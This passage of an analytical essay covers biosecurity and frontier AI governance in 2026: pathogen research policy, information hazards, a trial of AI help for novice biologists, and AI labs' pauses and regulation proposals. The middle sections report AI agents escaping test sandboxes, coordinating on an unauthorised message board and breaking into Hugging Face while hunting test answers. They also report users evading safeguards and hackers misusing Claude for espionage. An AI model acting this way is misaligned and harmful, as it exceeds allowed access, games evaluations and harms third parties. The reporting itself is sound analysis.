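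Wain-Hobson reads the policy as prohibiting work like the ferret studies, but the ban isn't absolute. Under another footnote, reviewers must weigh the possible contribution to vaccines and other countermeasures against the possible harm. Fouchier and Lipsitch could not agree on this comparison. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who want tighter regulation worry that the wording is too vague.

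The American Society for Microbiology (now ASM) has a more basic objection. It told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the policy would make it harder for the country to respond to outbreaks, and that the government should instead pay for better facilities and training. Better facilities would reduce accidents but would not stop other people from using what the researchers publish.

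The funding ban also can't stop a company that uses its own money, or a foreign laboratory that takes none from the United States. The government says it would need new laws to cover all American research. In the meantime, under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that the agency has already flagged stay on hold until it issues detailed guidance. NIH promised the guidance within 120 days, although the policy itself allows 180.

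### The anthrax letters

Laboratory staff can also release a pathogen on purpose. In the weeks after 11 September 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others became ill.

The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who developed anthrax vaccines at the US Army's main biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick. Investigators traced the spores to a flask in his care and said that he had worked unusual hours alone in the laboratory before the attacks. They suggested that he wanted to save his troubled vaccine programme by showing that the country needed it. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors had charged him, and the Justice Department closed the case in 2010.

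No court ever tested the evidence. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. The genetic evidence was consistent with their having come from Ivins's flask, but it did not prove the link as firmly as the Justice Department had claimed. Many other people had access to the flask, and some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the spores without anyone noticing. The FBI had also spent years wrongly pursuing another scientist, Steven Hatfill, who received a settlement worth millions of dollars from the government.

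There is less doubt about the kind of place the anthrax came from. It belonged to a strain that laboratories had used widely in defensive research, so the attacker probably got it, directly or indirectly, from people trying to protect the public. If the FBI was right, the attacker also got his training at the laboratory.

The United States responded by spending far more on biodefence, which gave many more people access to dangerous pathogens. Suppose, for illustration, that each person with access has a one in 100,000 chance of misusing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them will misuse it is then about 1% a year with 1,000 people and almost 10% with 10,000. Vetting can lower the risk from each person, but Ivins had passed the Army's checks for decades.

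### Secret research and suspicious rivals

A government may want to create a new pathogen in secret to find out what an enemy could do. In *Biological Threat Assessment* (2004), the weapons specialist Jonathan Tucker warned that this could make an attack more likely. The Department of Homeland Security was setting up a centre at Fort Detrick to study future biological threats, and much of its work would be secret. Tucker thought other governments would suspect the United States of developing weapons and might begin similar research. New pathogens could also leak, or a disloyal employee could steal them.

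The Biological Weapons Convention makes such suspicions hard to settle. It allows countries to keep pathogens for protective purposes, so whether a project is legal can depend on what its organisers intend. An outsider who sees scientists making a pathogen more dangerous can't easily tell whether they want to test a vaccine or build a weapon. Soviet scientists had already refused to believe that the United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969.

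In September 2001, the *New York Times* revealed several secret American projects. In one, officials planned to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had described in a journal, and test the American vaccine against it. This is a good case for defensive research, because the strain already existed and officials urgently needed to know whether the vaccine still worked. But the secrecy made even a reasonable project look suspicious. Tucker wanted the government to avoid creating hypothetical new threats and to accept more outside scrutiny.

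More scrutiny would also spread knowledge of the dangers. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* advises people who find a weakness in DNA screening to take as few steps as possible towards a real biological hazard. It suggests that any laboratory work should probably be done under government secrecy rules. A government that follows this advice keeps dangerous details from criminals, but gives rival governments more reason to worry. It could reduce both risks by telling other countries which projects it is running and why, while keeping the results secret. A suspicious rival might not believe it, though.

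### When the danger is information

Before 2001, most biological security measures controlled access to materials, for example through locked freezers and lists of restricted pathogens. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argue that information has become the greater concern. An *information hazard* is a risk that arises from spreading true information, so locking up pathogens does not reduce it.

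They recommend that scientists try to anticipate the hazard before doing the work. In the ferret dispute, the advisory board saw the papers after the experiments were over, when the only remaining choice was how much to publish. Lewis and colleagues give mousepox as another case. Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations accidentally made a virus that could kill vaccinated mice, and published their results in 2001. A rule that covered only research on dangerous human diseases would not have covered their work.

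The next recommendation is to ask how much the information would help good and bad actors, much as Shevlane and Dafoe do for technology in general. Scientists should then release it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors. For example, they might warn vaccine makers first, or describe a danger without explaining how to produce it.

In the third case, American researchers reported in 2013 what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin. They withheld its genetic sequence because they thought no existing antitoxin would work against it. Government scientists later found that an existing antitoxin did work, and the sequence became public. The secrecy had slowed down the people best placed to discover that the danger was smaller than it seemed. But the researchers could still release the sequence when the evidence changed, and they could not have withdrawn it once thousands of people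 had copied it.

Several teams may also hold the same dangerous information, and any one of them can publish it. If five teams each have a 20% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe, there is about a 67% chance that at least one will publish. Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. They propose that each team give some weight to the others' judgement, so that a team that alone wants to publish treats the others' reluctance as evidence that it may be wrong.

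### Why instructions are not enough

People who work from published instructions often fail. Kathleen Vogel and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, scholars of weapons programmes, have studied how much success depends on *tacit knowledge*, practical skill that is learned on the job and hard to write down. An experienced scientist may see from a sample that something has gone wrong, for example, but be unable to explain how they know.

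Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found that written procedures were not enough to move anthrax production to a new site, even within the Soviet weapons programme. Scientists at the new site needed years of work and help from people who had done the job before. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and members with scientific training, but its attempts to attack people with anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s are not known to have killed anyone. For its deadly attack on the Tokyo underground in 1995, it used a chemical weapon instead.

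This evidence suggests that a publication helps skilled people much more than beginners. It is less reassuring about defence laboratories, which train people as well as producing information. Most of it also dates from before scientists could order DNA by post and ask an AI model for help when an experiment failed.

### A trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could replace some of that practical experience. The study gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They worked without instructions from staff on five tasks that together represented the process of making a virus.

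Researchers randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other 77 could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the difference means very little. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five separate tasks. Its clearest advantage was in growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), though even this could have been chance. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from a slight disadvantage (0.74 times) to a large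 advantage (2.62 times).

Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. But over the eight weeks they became less convinced that AI was helping, while participants without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show people what to do with their hands.

The trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, but the tasks proved much harder. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial with so few successes would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting that effect.

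The setting was also easier than real life in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and they did not have to combine the tasks into one project. A malicious group would have to get the laboratory and materials and combine the tasks itself, all without attracting attention. But it could work for years, study at home and recruit a trained biologist. Five beginners completed the core tasks in eight weeks with only websites to guide them, which is also a little worrying.

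RAND and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio later analysed the messages between the participants and the models. According to Homeland Security Newswire's summary, the models often gave wrong advice, so a lack of hands-on skill was not the only obstacle. Developers can improve a model's advice more easily than they can give a beginner that skill.

### What developers say about newer models

Anthropic had released one of the models in the trial, Claude Opus 4, with extra protections in May 2025, saying it could not rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education make biological weapons. OpenAI took a similar precaution with GPT-5, which participants received about two weeks before the trial ended. The trial found that these models gave beginners no large benefit, but it was too small to show that the precautions were unnecessary, and it can't show whether the models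 of 2026 need them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse that included five cases in biology, three of them involving viruses. Wain-Hobson writes in *Anthropic Park 2* that all five users had tried to hide who they were and get around the model's safeguards. The virologist Marc Eloit said that people could have done everything he saw in the cases without AI, but that AI put the methods within reach of more people. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, said the cases worried him but were not evidence of an imminent attack. People who hide their identity may be concealing something worse or may only want to avoid a refusal, and Anthropic could not see what these users did in the laboratory.

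Another biologist, Kristian Andersen, described the work as basic research. He was concerned that companies like Anthropic "can decide whether they think that type of research should go on". They already do this to some extent, because they can refuse to help with an experiment anywhere in the world, while the American ban covers only federally funded research. But a refusal hinders an experienced virologist, who may not need the model's help, much less than it hinders a beginner.

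## Whether careful developers stay careful

An AI company can refuse to help a scientist whose intentions it doubts, but its own laboratory can still have accidents. In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) from four leading companies got into real organisations' computers during tests. Such accidents add to *G*, the careful developer's own harm, which had an arbitrary value of 5 in most of the earlier examples.

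### Agents that left their tests

The most serious case was at OpenAI. In July the company reduced the usual safeguards on several models to test how well they could attack software. The models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

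The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that outside investigators found about 700 agents had taken part in the attack, when people had assumed one or two. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board.

Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They were trying to do well on a test, and Fortune (2026) reports that they were looking for the test's answers in the company's data. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate said the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Joy had worried about this kind of accident, where an ordinary business does harm without anyone intending it.

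*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted missing several warning signs. The behaviour had first appeared in its research systems in May, more than two months before the attack. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI considered the incident a failure of alignment as much as of security. Better security would therefore solve only part of the problem, because the agents should not have been trying to escape.

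*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what three outside investigators learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Two of them work for METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and the third works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They covered events from 26 June to 13 July, so their review left out the weeks in which the behaviour first appeared. METR has since called for independent investigators to trace such behaviour to its causes in training and judge whether a company's remedies would work. The Decoder reports that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

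The other companies' accidents were smaller. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists them.

| Company | Date of disclosure | Who was affected | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 21 July | Hugging Face | Agents escaped a cybersecurity test |
| Anthropic | 30 July | Three organisations it did not name | Staff found the cases by reviewing 141,000 test runs |
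| Meta | 5 August | Another company | A "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular let the model reach the internet |
| Google | 18 September | Three companies | The test took place in May, and Google disclosed it after the Wall Street Journal asked |

Anthropic's figures work out to one affected organisation per 47,000 runs. That rate is low, but an AI company can quickly repeat that many runs, and each new model may be better at breaking in. The evidence is also incomplete, because outsiders know only about the cases that companies looked for and reported. In September, AI agents tried to break into a Canadian government website, and the research laboratory Transluce could not say with confidence that they were OpenAI's.

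Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reports that none of these break-ins had significant consequences. Accidents in 2026 therefore did little harm compared with what a determined criminal can do. But NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that more capable agents behaving the same way could disrupt digital infrastructure. If he is right, a value of *G* based on the accidents of 2026 would be much too low for the models of 2028.

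### Spies among the customers

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude in a campaign to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The company was highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers. They had claimed to be legitimate security testers, and they got into a small number of their targets. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The company banned the accounts it identified, warned the organisations and told the authorities.

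Strictly, this harm comes under *q* in the break-even condition, because malicious actors caused it with a technology the careful developer had built. The campaign is some evidence against the claim that a careful American company protects people from authoritarian states. The Chinese hackers could have used a Chinese model but chose Claude, probably because it was better or more convenient.

Anthropic replied that defenders need the same abilities, and that its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the evidence. The company also caught the campaign, though only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. It could not have done so if the hackers had been running an open-weight model on their own computers.

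### A promise withdrawn

Anthropic used to pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy that it would pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. It dropped that pledge in the version that took effect on 24 February 2026. If it lacks a significant lead over its competitors, it no longer promises to pause.

Anthropic's main reason was that stopping alone might make the world less safe. If careful developers paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do useful safety research. It also argued that governments had been slow to act, and that a single company could not meet the strictest security requirements by itself. In place of the pledge, it promised to publish safety goals and regular risk reports.

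This is the argument for founding Anthropic, applied to one of the company's own promises. It may be correct, and openly changing a promise is better than quietly breaking it. But people wanted the pledge to hold when rivals were close and the company had a lot to lose by pausing, and a promise to pause only when comfortably ahead doesn't cover that situation.

### Pauses that cost something

Later in 2026 the leading companies did hold back. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, after the attack on Hugging Face. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It halted the release of a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on 28 September after its researchers raised concerns.

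These decisions show that a leading company can stop, even in a close race. But they came after OpenAI's agents had attacked someone, so they are weaker evidence that a leading company would stop in time to prevent a first accident. Commercial interests also help explain the halted release, since customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and OpenAI already had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

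Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. It postponed *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January, and said it would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

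Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A six-week delay would use up nearly half of Anthropic's lead if its closest American rival were three months behind, and about a quarter of its lead over Chinese companies if the closest were six months behind. Amodei argues for staying ahead of authoritarian states, but a short delay mainly threatens Anthropic's lead over its American rivals, which Congress could slow down all at once.

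Developers who wait also give up more progress now than they would have a year ago. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that its models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, the models improve about as much in six weeks of 2026 as they did in twelve weeks of 2025.

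Other facts make the sacrifice look smaller. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in the largest share sale on record less than two weeks before. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), the company's smaller research projects continued, which would recover some of the lost time. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. We can't infer what investors thought of the delay from a single day's price, but they evidently did not panic. In September, when Amodei first called for a slowdown, the analyst Carolina Milanesi told TheWrap's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* that "safety credibility" was what investors in Anthropic were paying for. If so, competition can reward restraint, at least for a company whose customers and investors expect it.

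### What Amodei proposed

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains the delay and restates why he builds AI at all. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it. Anthropic's strategy, which he calls a "Race to the Top", is to show that careful practices are possible and make rivals want to copy them. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

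He admits that being ahead gives a company more influence over its rivals but also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote he adds that the strategy still works to some extent for a company that is behind. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues from this that a company that can raise standards from second place has less reason to race for first. He also thinks that the best practices in the industry are still far from adequate, so getting everyone to copy them would not be enough.

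Amodei rejects a complete pause for three reasons. He fears that authoritarian states would build AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes that people can build it safely. If Anthropic stopped believing that AI can be built safely, he writes, "we would stop". Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this or how he would find out if he was wrong.

The essay proposes an American law with five parts:

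- Companies would assess the risks of a new frontier model when they begin training it or using it internally, as well as before they sell it.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors, except for safety work.
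- Regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability levels until their safety and security had improved to match.

The waiting period addresses *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. If each new model helps produce the next one faster, people have less time to find its faults before they affect later models. Anthropic is trying a short waiting period itself, and will not use a new model for research into greater capabilities for 14 days after training. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments, which is candid given February's change of policy.

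### What Altman and Brockman proposed

A few hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how far superintelligence exceeds human abilities, with a limit that could rise as safety methods improve. They argue that people might be unable to control an AI vastly beyond their understanding, even if it shared their values perfectly. They also want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Companies would first have to show that people can still monitor what the model is doing.

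To measure capability, they suggest using *perplexity* alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI has decided to publish its own figures. But its chief scientist has acknowledged that figures from different laboratories are hard to compare and miss some improvements, such as better step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. OpenAI also calculates its figures with internal code that outsiders can't check.

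Altman and Brockman write that September's pause came "at a real competitive cost", and that they make safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control. Their essay doesn't say who would check whether a company had kept to a limit, or what would happen if it hadn't. Amodei wants a law because a single company that refused to comply could endanger everyone.

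### Do the leaders want protection from competitors?

Critics accuse the leading companies of *regulatory capture*, or shaping rules to protect themselves from competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that only established companies could afford the new obligations. A coordinated slowdown would also let them spend less on training without fear that a more aggressive rival would overtake them. Amodei has asked for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies can discuss safety, but companies would also need such an exemption to form a cartel.

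The magazine also questions how independent the evaluators are. It says that Anthropic is paying one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, $1 billion over five years, and that METR gets some of its money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. METR's finding about how fast Anthropic was moving did not favour the company, but an evaluator with no such connections would be easier to trust.

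The attack on Hugging Face, in which a careful developer's agents broke in, gives the critics a good example. The magazine reports that the safeguards on Claude, another careful developer's model, prevented Hugging Face from using it to analyse the attack, so the company turned to the open-weight model GLM.

Supporters of the proposals reply that the law would apply only to frontier companies. California's SB 53 already limits its strictest requirements to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules, and opposes weakening companies' legal liability for harm. A company that only wanted protection would have little reason to take either position. The economist Alex Tabarrok offers another reply, reported by UA.News, that regulatory capture usually happens slowly and out of sight, whereas people are arguing about AI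 rules in public.

The effect on competition would depend on the rule's details. If a regulator stopped the leading model at a capability threshold, companies below the threshold could catch up. Requiring every small developer to pay for an audit would instead help the leader. A rule can benefit the company that proposed it and still make people safer, so Anthropic's motives matter less than what the rule would require of Anthropic.

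### Why each rival thinks it should lead

OpenAI and Anthropic still justify building AI in much the same way. In 2023 Altman, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that trying to stop the creation of superintelligence would be risky and difficult, "So we have to get it right." Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or hand it to authoritarian powers.

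A company's staff know the commercial reasons for their own compromises, but they see a rival's from the outside and may put similar ones down to carelessness. People who stop believing that their company is careful are also more likely to leave, so those who remain tend to share that belief. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who worked at OpenAI and then resigned from Anthropic, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives".

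Suppose, in a hypothetical example, that two companies are equally careful, and whichever finishes first has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if neither hurries, or 14% if they race. Each believes its own chance is only 5%, even in a race, and its rival's is 20%, so each thinks that winning would cut the risk by three-quarters. They race, and the true risk rises from 10% to 14%, even though neither company is lying or malicious. Each would need reliable information about the other to discover the mistake, and OpenAI says it doesn't have that information.

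Governments can reason in the same way. President Trump dismissed the September call for a slowdown by saying "whoever wins with AI wins". An official in Beijing who thought the United States was the dangerous power could make Amodei's argument about authoritarian states with the names changed.

### Who can enforce the rules

By the end of November 2026, several outside checks on AI companies existed, but the ones that reached furthest into the laboratories were voluntary.

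| Check | What it involves | What happens if a company refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders work inside the company | No legal penalty |
| White House accord of September 2026 | Internal controls and outside auditors | No legal penalty |
| Federal review before release | Government gets confidential access for up to 30 days | No legal penalty |
| California's SB 53 | Publishing a safety framework and reporting serious incidents | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
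| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Similar duties | Fines |
| European Union's AI Act | Assessing and reducing serious risks from the most capable models | Fines from the European Commission |
| Liability | Paying for harm that a company's carelessness causes | A court can order payment |

An executive order established a federal review that gives officials time to examine a model before its developer shares it with other trusted partners (Internet Governance Project, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, but Mowshowitz reports that neither company has given evaluators an employee's full access, partly to protect trade secrets.

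SB 53 is enforceable, but it leaves each company to write its own safety framework. A developer can rewrite a promise it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons. The fines are also small for a company like Anthropic, whose share sale raised about 81,000 times the maximum for a single violation. Anthropic's own *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that transparency laws are no longer sufficient. Liability may be a stronger deterrent, but victims can sue only after the harm, and nobody could sue after a large enough catastrophe.

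Amodei wants Congress to let a regulator stop a training run if the safeguards are inadequate, a power no American regulator yet has. How well that power worked would depend on how much the regulator could find out for itself. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the AI race to the Boeing 737 Max, which it uses as an example of self-regulation failing under competitive pressure. Boeing hid the plane's limitations while it was trying to catch up with Airbus. But aviation already had a regulator that could ground aircraft, and that regulator had left much of the work of certifying the 737 Max to Boeing's own employees.
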